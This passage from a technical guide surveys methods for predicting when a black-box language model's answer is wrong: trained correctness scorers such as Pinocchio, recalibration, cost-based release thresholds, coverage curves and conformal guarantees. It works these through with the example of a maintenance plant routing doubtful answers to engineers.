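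Others have had less success with the method. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports AUROC values mostly between 0.59 and 0.73 for APRICOT on TriviaQA with other answering models. For *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem ran the published code with default settings and got 0.41 to 0.54, about chance. They acknowledge that tuning the method for each task would probably have helped. Ulmer and colleagues had tried 50 training configurations for every combination of model and dataset, and a company copying the method will probably need to do something similar.

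### Pooling the mistakes of several models

A scorer tied to one model becomes much less useful when the provider retires that model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as a single scorer on graded answers from eight models to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For comparison, they trained a separate scorer for each model, using the same total number of answers. The single scorer's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average.

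It also worked on models absent from its training data. It reached 0.876 on answers from Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.853 for a scorer trained on that model's own answers. On Qwen3-32B, both reached about 0.88.

Xiao and colleagues found that models have no advantage in judging their own answers. After the same training, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did. When both predicted from the question alone, they did about equally well. An operator can therefore choose a scorer for its ability and price, even if it is unrelated to the model behind the API.

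Xiao and colleagues also withheld parts of the input to see what the scorer relied on. The scorer could predict correctness to some extent from the question alone, because different models tend to get the same questions wrong. Adding the chosen option raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, as the scorer could compare it with what it had learned about the subject. Adding the full wording of the response improved its predictions further. At the plant, a small scorer is unlikely to have learned the correct torque for a particular coupling, so it would have to rely mostly on the type of question and the wording.

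The scorer transferred less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, the scorer trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (both about 0.90), but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other. Remapping its scores using labels for 5% of the new dataset reduced its ECE to 0.031.

### Pinocchio

Pinocchio, which Hayes and colleagues released in September 2026, applies the same idea to much stronger models. Its training set contains 32,419 answers from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, and the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B.

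The main difficulty was finding enough mistakes to train on, because strong models get nearly everything right on many popular benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues chose 20 benchmarks, giving priority to those on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. More than half of the training answers are to questions with images, where errors are more common. With only 1,000 text answers in the training set, adding the answers to image questions also raised AUROC on text from 0.730 to 0.789.

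A program labeled the answers on 15 of the benchmarks by matching them against the correct ones. GPT-5-mini graded the answers on the other five using a rubric. An audit found grading problems in 18 of 12,972 labels. Refusals and blank answers counted as wrong.

The scorer is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts both text and images. Its prompt gives the name of the benchmark, the name of the answering model, the question and the answer, and then asks whether the answer is correct. The options are "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The scorer runs once and the software compares the logits of the two options:

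$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{z_{ii}}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_{ii}}}$$

If the torque answer produced logits of 1.20 for "i" and 1.52 for "ii", the score would be 0.58 and the plant would hold the answer.

Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863 on 1,953 answers to questions kept out of training. The best single-pass baseline, which combined a self-reported number with answer length, reached 0.649. On the text questions, Pinocchio scored 0.868 and Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities for decisions, scored 0.666.

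Pinocchio's calibration was less impressive, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.107. Self-reports remapped using labelled answers had an ECE of 0.009, but their AUROC was only 0.644. About 100 labels from the intended use can remove much of Pinocchio's calibration error.

Hayes and colleagues say the test answers came from the models used in training, but their breakdown of the main comparison covers only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. The 0.863 may therefore mostly reflect results on the weaker models. The separately reported results for the four stronger models are nearly as good, ranging from 0.852 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 to 0.862 for Kimi 3.

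Pinocchio also scored answers from thirteen models that were not in its training data. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 and ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained, the AUROC was 0.804. Performance on unseen models matters to any company whose provider replaces its models several times a year.

This transfer depended on including weaker models in the training set. A version trained only on the four strong models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding GPT-5-mini raised the average to 0.778, and adding the other two weaker models raised it to 0.814. Each addition also enlarged the training set, but size probably explains little of the gain, because training on 5,000 answers in a separate test reached 96% of the full AUROC. Weaker models make more mistakes, and more obvious ones, which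 may be why adding them helped.

The scorer's size hardly mattered. A version with 0.8 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the main one, scored 0.861 on text answers. Hayes and colleagues offer this version for download, and it can't process images.

### Weak points in the comparison

Some of the methods compared with Pinocchio were at a disadvantage. Sampling from commercial models was expensive, so Hayes and colleagues first computed the repeated-answer scores using answers from Qwen3-VL-8B instead of the models under test. Those scores don't measure how well the methods work when the repeated answers come from the model being tested.

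Their test on three open models, which sampled the answering model itself, is fairer. Pinocchio kept a wide lead there:

| Answering model | Best repeated-answer score | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.574 | 0.811 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.588 | 0.806 |
| Devstral 2 24B | 0.553 | 0.836 |

These were the hard questions on which repeated answers barely work. Hayes and colleagues give no Pinocchio result for TriviaQA, where semantic entropy did much better. The only self-report they tested was a single number, which is the weakest form. Asking for a full distribution over several candidate answers did clearly better in Wang and Zhang's comparison, but nobody has yet compared Pinocchio with that prompt.

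A more serious problem is the benchmark label in Pinocchio's prompt. The models got 85% of the answers right on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. A scorer that sees the label can rank most pairs of answers from these two benchmarks correctly without reading either answer. Based on the published sizes and accuracies of the 20 benchmarks, a scorer that returned only each benchmark's average accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on the test set, compared with 0.649 for the best baseline, which did not use the label.

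Pinocchio's AUROC fell to 0.813 without the benchmark and model names, and was 0.850 with only the model name removed. Even 0.813 may overstate how well the scorer would work for a company whose questions are all of one kind, because it can often recognise a benchmark from the style of its questions.

Scoring each benchmark separately removes this advantage. The average is then 0.79, ranging from 0.56 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam to 0.96 on LiveBench. The lowest figure is based on only 11 right answers, so it could easily be too low or too high. When the benchmarks are grouped by difficulty, AUROC was lowest on the easiest ones. It was 0.724 where models got at least 65% of answers right, compared with 0.909 in the middle group and 0.840 where they got less than 40% right. The plant's assistant is right 95% of the time, which is more often than models were on even the easiest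 benchmark in the set.

Hayes and colleagues also limited input length in training, cutting answers at 800 characters and questions at 1,500. Shortening the answers to 200 characters lowered AUROC to 0.790, while allowing 1,600 raised it only to 0.869, so 800 was enough for most of the test answers. The question limit would be a bigger problem for the plant, which sends manual pages with every question, because 1,500 characters is only about 250 words. The scorer's input would often lack the table that gives the torque as 65, so the scorer couldn't check the 85 against the manual.

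It is also unclear how well Pinocchio would handle maintenance questions. Hayes and colleagues retrained it four times, leaving out five benchmarks each time, and AUROC was 0.875 on the left-out benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. But closely related benchmarks stayed in the training set. For example, one scorer trained without the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam was still trained on the image questions. AUROC was lower when they left out whole domains, though they don't say by how much. All the training data was in English.

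### Questions on which the models disagreed

A scorer could do well on a mixed test set by recognising hard questions and marking every answer to them as doubtful. Such a scorer would be of little use to the plant, which needs it to score right and wrong answers to the same torque question differently.

Hayes and colleagues first tested whether Pinocchio uses the answer by deleting the question from the prompt. AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.805, which they take as evidence that it does. But they left the benchmark label in the prompt, and that label alone could give an AUROC of about 0.75.

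Their second test is much more convincing. They compared only answers to the same question, using the 397 test questions that at least one model had answered correctly and at least one incorrectly (2,389 answers in all). Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.726, whereas a scorer that responds only to a question's difficulty would get 0.5, because it gives every answer to that question the same score.

Pinocchio could still have relied on the model names, for example by always scoring Claude Fable 5 above GPT-5-mini. To test this, Hayes and colleagues swapped answers between models but left the names in place, so an answer from GPT-5-mini might appear under Claude Fable 5's name. Across 14,687 such combinations, the scores still tracked whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.705, so Pinocchio must be using the answer's text. The test can't rule out that it is partly recognising the style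 of a stronger model.

Hedging words do not explain the AUROC. Removing phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" from every answer hardly changed it, and inserting them lowered it by less than 0.02.

### A classifier that combines existing scores

In their August 2026 paper, Mbacke and colleagues propose a method that combines the confidence scores an operator already has with a record of how the model did on similar questions. The method does not need a language model as a scorer.

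The operator divides the labelled set into a training part and a reference part. For each new question, the software finds the 20 reference questions with the closest embeddings. It records whether the model answered each one correctly and how similar each is to the new question. A logistic regression or a random forest takes these facts and the existing confidence scores as input. Both are standard classifiers that train quickly on an ordinary computer.

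A much simplified logistic regression for the plant might use only the self-reported confidence *s* and the share *m* of similar questions answered correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-4 + 2s + 5m)}}$$

These weights are invented, and in practice training would set them. Suppose the model reports 0.9 for the torque answer but got only 12 of the 20 most similar questions right. The sum in the exponent is −4 + 1.8 + 3.0 = 0.8, and the score is 0.69, so the plant holds the answer. With 19 of the 20 right, the same self-report would give a score of 0.93.

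Mbacke and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions: common-sense reasoning, school science, real Google searches, and the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Each set had between 4,326 and 10,000 questions. GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions answered all four sets, and Llama 4 Maverick answered three. The software drew 21 answers per question, one to release and 20 to compute repeated-answer scores.

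For the three GPT-4.1 models, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. It beat the best existing score in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.03 on average, and almost tied in the twelfth. Its ECE was 0.04 or lower throughout. On the Google searches, the classifier had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4.1's self-reports.

Drawing 21 answers is too expensive for many uses, so Mbacke and colleagues also tried a version that uses only one answer, its self-report and the similar questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, on average only about 0.015 higher than that of the self-report alone. The record of similar questions therefore adds little by itself, and most of the gain comes from combining many scores. However, these question sets were broad, and the closest past questions may be much more informative at the plant, where technicians ask about the same few hundred machines.

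The operator has to train a new classifier for each dataset, which takes little computing but requires a few thousand labelled answers. The classifier could also use a Pinocchio score as an input, which seems promising but is untested.

### A proxy that imitates the answering model

In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a small open model, the proxy, to write like the model behind the API, without using right-or-wrong labels. Because the operator runs the proxy, it can read the proxy's logits, whereas the API hides those of the original model.

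The training set contains 100 prompts with 10 answers each from the target model. The proxy, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, learns to reproduce those answers. A second small model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the proxy's answers from the target's. The two models train in turn until the discriminator can no longer tell the answers apart.

To score an answer, the software feeds the target's text through the proxy and records the logits at each token. The method then uses two quantities. One measures how evenly the proxy spreads its support over the likeliest tokens. The other measures how strong that support is in total. If *K* is the number of candidate tokens and *α<sub>k</sub>* the logit of each, with negative values set to zero, the second quantity is

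$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens. Logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 4 and 2, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. But *EU* is 2/20 = 0.10 in the first case and 2/8 = 0.25 in the second, and the method treats the higher value as a sign of missing knowledge. The software multiplies the two quantities for each token and averages the result over the most uncertain fifth of the answer.

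With GPT-4 as the target, AUROC was 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on BioASQ (biomedical questions) and 0.69 on TriviaQA, for an average of 0.73. The best repeated-answer method averaged 0.62. The entropy of the proxy's token probabilities, an ordinary measure of uncertainty, averaged 0.70, so using raw logits added only about 0.03.

Training on GPT-4's answers also helped less than the method's design suggests. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama 3's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81. Most of the signal seems to come from how plausible the answer is to a small model, regardless of who wrote it. The target models are also old: the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Qwen3-32B. Half of the training prompts came from the same datasets as the test questions, which may have improved the results.

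### How many labels each design needs

The AUROC figures below come from different questions and different answering models, so they can't show which design is best.

| Scorer | Training data | Right-or-wrong labels | Answers per score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 12,000 questions per dataset | Yes | 1 | 0.72–0.81 (GPT-3.5) |
| Xiao and colleagues | About 10,000 answers from each of eight models | Yes | 1 | 0.88 (two unseen models) |
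| Pinocchio | 32,419 answers from seven models | Yes | 1 | 0.81 (thirteen unseen models) |
| Mbacke and colleagues, all scores | 4,326–10,000 questions per dataset | Yes | 21 | 0.71–0.91 |
| Mbacke and colleagues, one answer | The same | Yes | 1 | 0.64–0.89 |
| Cui and colleagues | 1,000 answers from the target | No | 1 | 0.73 (GPT-4) |

The plant would struggle to train a scorer like Pinocchio from scratch. In Hayes and colleagues' tests, 2,000 training answers were enough to reach 91% of the full AUROC, but nearly half of those answers were wrong, so the set contained roughly 950 errors. If the plant's assistant is wrong 5% of the time, someone would have to grade about 19,000 answers to find that many. Grading the answers with the lowest self-reports first would find errors faster, but the training set would then contain few of the confident errors that the plant most needs to catch.

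Downloading Pinocchio avoids that work because the training labels already exist. The plant would still need a labelled set to check whether the scores predict mistakes in torque values and valve settings. It should also run the full-distribution self-report on the same answers, because that method needs no training and may do just as well on questions the assistant usually gets right.

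## Turning a score into a decision to release or hold an answer

The plant's software needs a rule that uses each score to decide whether to release the answer to the technician or hold it for an engineer. If the score is an accurate probability, the plant can derive the rule from the costs of a review and a mistake. Raw scores are seldom accurate probabilities, so the plant has to correct them first.

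### Recalibration

Recalibration converts each raw score into an estimate of how often answers with that score are right. The operator works out the conversion from a set of labelled answers and applies it to every later score, without changing the monitor.

Platt scaling does this with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

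*s* is the raw score and *p* the corrected one. The number *a* spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and *b* moves them all up or down. A fitting program picks the pair that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled answers. If the plant's monitor is overconfident, fitting might give *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.5. A raw score of 0.99 then becomes 0.96, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.78, and the torque answer's 0.58 becomes 0.44.

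Temperature scaling is a simpler version of Platt scaling that adjusts *a* and leaves *b* at zero. When Mbacke and colleagues applied it to GPT-4.1's self-reports, ECE fell from 0.322 to 0.016 on the Google searches but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA. One likely reason is that temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so it can't fix high confidence on questions that the model mostly gets wrong. Platt scaling can push such scores below 0.5 by adjusting *b*.

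Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. The program sorts the labelled answers by score and gives each right answer a 1 and each wrong one a 0. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the program averages the two, and it repeats this until no drops remain. Suppose five answers score 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and the first and third are wrong. The values start as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and end as 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. A new answer scoring 0.85 would get a probability of 1, based on two right answers.

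That example is extreme, but it shows why isotonic regression can overfit a small labelled set, as *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns. Platt scaling needs fewer labels, but it will be biased if the true relation between score and accuracy doesn't follow its S-shaped curve. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a third option, histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. The paper's version requires at least ten answers per bin to guard against overfitting, while isotonic regression has no such minimum.

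Hayes and colleagues tested recalibration on answers from four open models absent from Pinocchio's training data (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 2 7B and Granite 4.1 30B). They fitted the conversion on 100 labelled answers and measured the error on the rest, repeating this with 25 random splits. Average ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.058 with isotonic regression and to 0.076 with Platt scaling. When they instead withheld whole subject areas from training, ECE fell from 0.271 to 0.080 with isotonic regression and to 0.050 with Platt scaling. Neither method is reliably better at this sample size.

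As few as 50 labels can improve calibration. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, fitted a single temperature to the scores of Jev, the commercial decision model. The median ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.059 with 50 labels and to 0.058 with 400. The extra labels could add little because the conversion has only one number to adjust. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) also found large gains from 50 examples, although two sets of school mathematics problems needed more.

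The plant will probably need many more labels than the 100 in Hayes and colleagues' test. Small open models make plenty of mistakes on hard benchmarks, so those 100 answers probably included dozens of wrong ones, while a random 100 from the plant would include about five. The plant also needs its estimates to be most precise near the threshold. If 95% of the answers in some score range are right, an estimate based on 100 of them will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, and one based on 400 by about 1.

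### A threshold from costs

Let *R* be the cost of a review and *E* the cost of releasing a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, releasing it costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, while holding it costs *R*. Releasing is cheaper when

$$(1-p)E < R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold has the lowest expected cost when the probabilities are accurate. If an engineer's review costs $10 and a wrong answer costs $200 in damaged equipment and lost time, the threshold is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95. The torque answer has a corrected probability of 0.44, so releasing it would cost $112 on average, and the plant should pay $10 for the review instead.

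*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses the same rule to decide which support tickets to route automatically. An error there costs five times as much as a review, which gives a threshold of 0.80. The plant has also been using 0.80, but at $10 per review, that threshold would be right only if a wrong answer cost $50.

The formula depends on several assumptions, the most important being that the monitor's probabilities are accurate. If the monitor overstates each probability by 0.04, an answer that scores 0.95 is right only 91% of the time, and releasing it costs $18 on average, compared with $10 for a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that expected cost rises with the size of this kind of bias, whether the monitor is overconfident or underconfident.

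The formula also assumes that engineers catch every wrong answer they review, that they have time to review every held answer, and that *R* includes the cost of making the technician wait. If they caught only 80% of the wrong answers they reviewed, each review would be worth less and the threshold would drop to 1 − 10/(0.8 × 200), or about 0.94.

Finally, someone has to know what a review costs and what an error costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of a review by multiplying the time it took by the reviewer's hourly pay, and estimated the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose. The plant's error costs vary far more than its review costs. A wrong part number that costs $20 to sort out gives a threshold of 0.50, while a wrong valve setting that could cost $50,000 gives 0.9998. No labelled set of practical size could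 show that a monitor's scores are accurate to four decimal places, so the plant should send every valve setting to an engineer.

Some companies let the model decide when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on tasks such as loan approval and hotel bookings, telling eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini acted on its own more often than not once accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%. A line of ordinary code would match the formula every time, but GPT-5-mini matched it in 65% of its decisions. That rose to 87% when the researchers told it that an error was four times as bad as asking and gave it more room to reason.

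### How the error rate changes the result

Suppose the plant sets its threshold so that the monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. As a yes-or-no test, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.80, close to the best black-box scores on easier questions. Of the 10,000 daily answers, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. The plant holds 2,300 answers, of which 400 (17%) are wrong. It releases the other 7,700, of which 100 (1.3%) are wrong.

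The engineers will therefore find nothing wrong with about five of every six answers they check. Right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so holding even a modest share of the right ones produces more false alarms than errors caught. The reviews are still worth it. They cost $23,000 a day and the 100 released errors cost $20,000, for a total of $43,000. Without a monitor, the plant would pay $100,000 a day whether it released everything (500 errors at $200 each) or reviewed everything (10,000 reviews at $10 each).

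The same monitor gives very different results if the assistant's error rate changes:

| Answers that are wrong | Held | Wrong among held | Wrong among released | Cost with monitor | Cheapest option without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,060 | 3.9% | 0.25% | $24,600 | $20,000 (release all) |
| 5% | 2,300 | 17% | 1.3% | $43,000 | $100,000 (either) |
| 20% | 3,200 | 50% | 5.9% | $112,000 | $100,000 (review all) |

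At these costs, reviewing a group of answers saves money when more than 5% of them are wrong. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, fewer than 5% of even the held answers are wrong, so using the monitor wastes money. If it is wrong 20% of the time, more than 5% of the released answers are wrong, and the plant would do better to review them too. Moving the threshold would help in both cases, so a company that switches to a more accurate model should reconsider its threshold.

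### Coverage and released error rate

To compare thresholds, the operator sorts the labelled answers by score, from highest to lowest, and moves down the list. At each point it records the coverage, which is the share of answers released so far, and the released error rate, which is the share of those that are wrong. Plotting one against the other gives a curve. Here are four points on a possible curve for the plant:

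| Released per day | Coverage | Released error rate | Error rate of the newly added answers | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% | $64,000 |
| 7,700 | 77% | 1.3% | 2.2% | $43,000 |
| 9,000 | 90% | 2.6% | 10% | $56,000 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 5.0% | 27% | $100,000 |

Of these points, 77% coverage is the cheapest. Going from 77% to 90% releases another 1,300 answers, of which 10% are wrong, so the plant saves $13,000 on reviews but pays $26,000 for errors. This loss is easy to miss because the error rate among released answers is still only 2.6%. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore much stricter than a target of 95% accuracy among released answers, which the plant's assistant would meet without a monitor.

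A manager may still want a fixed limit on released errors, for example to satisfy a customer. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of answers that an operator must hold to meet one. If *μ* is the overall error rate and *α* the limit, that share is

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

To meet a 1% limit, the plant must hold at least 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, of its answers. That minimum is enough only if all of the roughly 400 held answers are wrong, which would require a perfect monitor. With the monitor in the table, the plant would have to hold between 2,300 and 6,000 answers.

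Real curves can drop sharply at strict targets. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, graded 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a very small open model that got 81% of them right. Almost all the questions came from the reading test SQuAD. They compared a probe of the model's hidden states with scorers that use only the text, in the form of embeddings of the passage, question and answer. The last three columns show how many answers each score could release at a given accuracy:

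| Score | AUROC | At 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of hidden states | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only scorer, random forest | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Text-only scorer, linear | 0.80 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Average log-probability | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Self-report | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Three of the scores have the same AUROC, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranges from 9% to 23%. AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, while coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on whether a few wrong answers rank near the top. The plant should therefore choose between monitors by their coverage at the error rate it needs.

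The self-report took only eight different values, and even the answers with the highest value were less than 90% accurate. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of every score, including the self-report, to 0.02 or less, but it did not change coverage. A stronger model would probably rate itself better than Gemma 2 2B does. A company that uses an API could not use the probe.

### Pinocchio's routing simulations

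Hayes and colleagues ran a similar test with Pinocchio on answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. Depending on the model, Pinocchio could release 27% to 35% of answers at 90% accuracy and 14% to 21% at 95%. The questions were hard, and only about 52% of the answers were right. By Kotte's formula, a perfect monitor could have released up to 58% of answers at 90% accuracy and 55% at 95%, so Pinocchio could release roughly half as many as a perfect monitor at 90% and about a third as many at 95%.

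Hayes and colleagues also report that a company can reach 95% system accuracy by reviewing the 79% of answers with the lowest scores, whereas it would have to review 100% in random order. The 100% figure looks wrong, because system accuracy counts both the released answers and the reviewed ones, which the reviewers have corrected. If 48% of answers are wrong and the company reviews a random 90%, only about 4.8% of all answers remain wrong, which gives 95.2% system accuracy. Random review therefore needs about 90%, so using the scores reduces the share of answers reviewed by about 11 percentage points rather than 21.

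However, the 79% doesn't fit the other results from the same simulation either. The highest-scoring group made up 34% to 43% of the answers and was 88% to 90% accurate. For GPT-5.2, releasing that group and reviewing everything else would leave errors in 43% × 11.5% = 4.9% of all answers. That meets the target with 57% of answers reviewed, and the other two models would need at most 65% and 66% reviewed. On these figures, the true saving is larger than the reported one.

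The 95% may apply only to the answers released without review. Random order would then indeed require reviewing every answer, since about half of any random group is wrong. But GPT-5-mini could release only 14% of its answers at that accuracy, so 86% would need review, whereas the paper reports 78%. The coverage figures are easier to interpret and a better basis for planning.

### An exact bound on released errors

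A coverage curve comes from a sample, so a threshold can look good by luck. When Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for their linear text-only scorer to reach 97% accuracy, accuracy on held-out answers was only 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

To bound the error rate among released answers, the plant can fix the threshold, draw a random sample of the answers that would be released, and have engineers grade them. Suppose they grade 299 and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The plant can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong.

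If the sample does contain errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives the corresponding limit. For *k* errors among *n* answers, it is the error rate *u* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The plant needs 473 released answers to support an error rate below 1% if one of them is wrong, and 628 if two are. *COIN* (2025) uses this bound to choose thresholds for question answering.

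A good monitor can easily fail such a test. If its true released error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 answers will contain no errors only 22% of the time. With 2,000 graded answers, the test allows up to 12 errors, and the same monitor would pass about 80% of the time. At 77% coverage, the plant's released error rate is 1.3%, so it should either raise the threshold or make a weaker claim, such as a rate below 2%.

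The 95% also holds only for a single threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tries twenty thresholds on the same answers and keeps the best is more likely to pick one that did well by luck. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one half of the labelled set and test it on the other. Kotte instead uses all the labels, starting at the strictest threshold and lowering it step by step until a test fails. This procedure can end on a threshold that is too low only if the first such threshold it reaches passes its test, and each test limits the chance of that mistake.

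Kotte tested three such bounds on 716 combinations of open model, dataset, score and error limit. With error limits of up to 20%, the most successful bound certified a threshold in only 80 of them, often because the models' error rates were far above the limit. Thresholds chosen by rule of thumb missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods provide guarantees for any distribution of scores, but they require the labelled and future answers to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined answers is equally likely. A random sample from an unchanging stream of questions meets this condition.

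Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits the average of a loss that can only fall, or stay the same, as the system becomes more cautious. The plant can count a loss of 1 for an answer that is both wrong and released, and 0 for any other. It then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{(\text{wrong answers released in the labelled set}) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

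The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is wrong and gets released. With 1,000 labelled answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong ones. The chance of releasing a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 1%.

This limits errors as a share of all questions. The plant's 100 released errors are 1.0% of its 10,000 questions but 1.3% of its 7,700 released answers. If a monitor released only a fifth of the answers, released errors equal to 1% of all questions would be 5% of the released answers.

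The method can't limit the released error rate directly, because raising the threshold sometimes raises that rate. If 2 of 100 released answers are wrong and a higher threshold holds back one right answer, the rate rises from 2.00% to 2.02%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail by a wide margin for losses that behave this way.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, avoid this problem by using a different sum. A released wrong answer adds 1 − *α*, a released right answer subtracts *α*, and a held answer counts as zero. The total is zero or less exactly when the error rate among released answers is at most *α*. They require this to hold at the chosen threshold and every stricter one, with a small safety margin. The guarantee becomes exact only as the labelled set grows without limit. In tests on two small open models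 with *α* set to 15%, the error rate among released answers averaged 14.3% on CoQA, with 46.2% of answers released, and 13.8% on a set of medical exam questions, with 58.7% released.

Other methods have guarantees that also hold for small labelled sets. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) proposes a method that controls errors among the cases the system selects as trustworthy. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the original method to procedures whose threshold changes little when one labelled example is added or removed.

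These methods work with any score, so they do not require log-probabilities. Older conformal methods for language models did, but *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated answers instead. Its software sends each question to the model about 30 times and ranks the different answers by how often they occur. It breaks ties using the entropy of the whole group of answers and each answer's similarity to the most common one. It then returns every answer that ranks above a cut-off computed from the labelled set.

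The guarantee covers this set of answers. For the coupling bolts, the software might return 85 and 65, and the set would count as correct because it includes 65. On TriviaQA, with an allowed error rate of 20%, sets from Llama 2 13B contained a right answer 80.1% of the time and averaged 2.2 answers. A technician needs a single torque, so the plant would have to hold any set with more than one for an engineer.

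If an answer is released whenever the set contains only one, the guarantee does not apply to the released answers. Suppose 90% of 1,000 sets contain the right answer and 600 sets have a single member. All 100 sets that lack the right answer could be among those 600, and 17% of the released answers would then be wrong. The method's ranking was also only slightly better than chance on the hard questions that Hayes and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B.

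### Which cases the guarantees cover

| Method | What it limits | Cases it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound | Released error rate, with 95% confidence | All answers released at a fixed threshold |
| Conformal risk control | Chance of a released error | All questions, and all labelled sets the operator might have drawn |
| Lin and Dong's method | Released error rate, approximately | All released answers, for a large labelled set |
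| Conformal answer sets | Chance that the set lacks a right answer | All questions, and all labelled sets the operator might have drawn |

The binomial bound gives the plant more assurance about its own threshold. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the error rate is low enough on average over possible labelled sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through too many errors.

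No method in the table provides any information about a particular answer or type of question. The plant's 1.3% error rate could come from 7,000 routine answers with 44 errors (0.6%) and 700 torque values with 56 errors (8%). If torque errors are the dangerous ones, the plant needs a separate labelled set and a separate threshold for them.

None of the guarantees hold when the questions change, because the labelled answers no longer represent the answers to the new questions. If the plant installs a new line of pumps, the assistant may make more mistakes, and an answer with the same score may be less likely to be right. Alves and Vermeersch applied their scorers to six new question sets on which the model's accuracy was 65% instead of 81%. Even with new thresholds chosen on the new answers, the text-only scorers could release at most 0.4% of those answers at 95% accuracy.

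Kotte applied thresholds certified on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the error rate on the new dataset was above the limit, and 14 of the thresholds failed to keep errors within the limit. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not prevent this. A stricter procedure, which received the correct label for every answer and kept retesting, certified none of the 16. Where the limit was achievable, this procedure still released 65% to 97% of the answers.

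## Adding the monitor to a running system and keeping it valid

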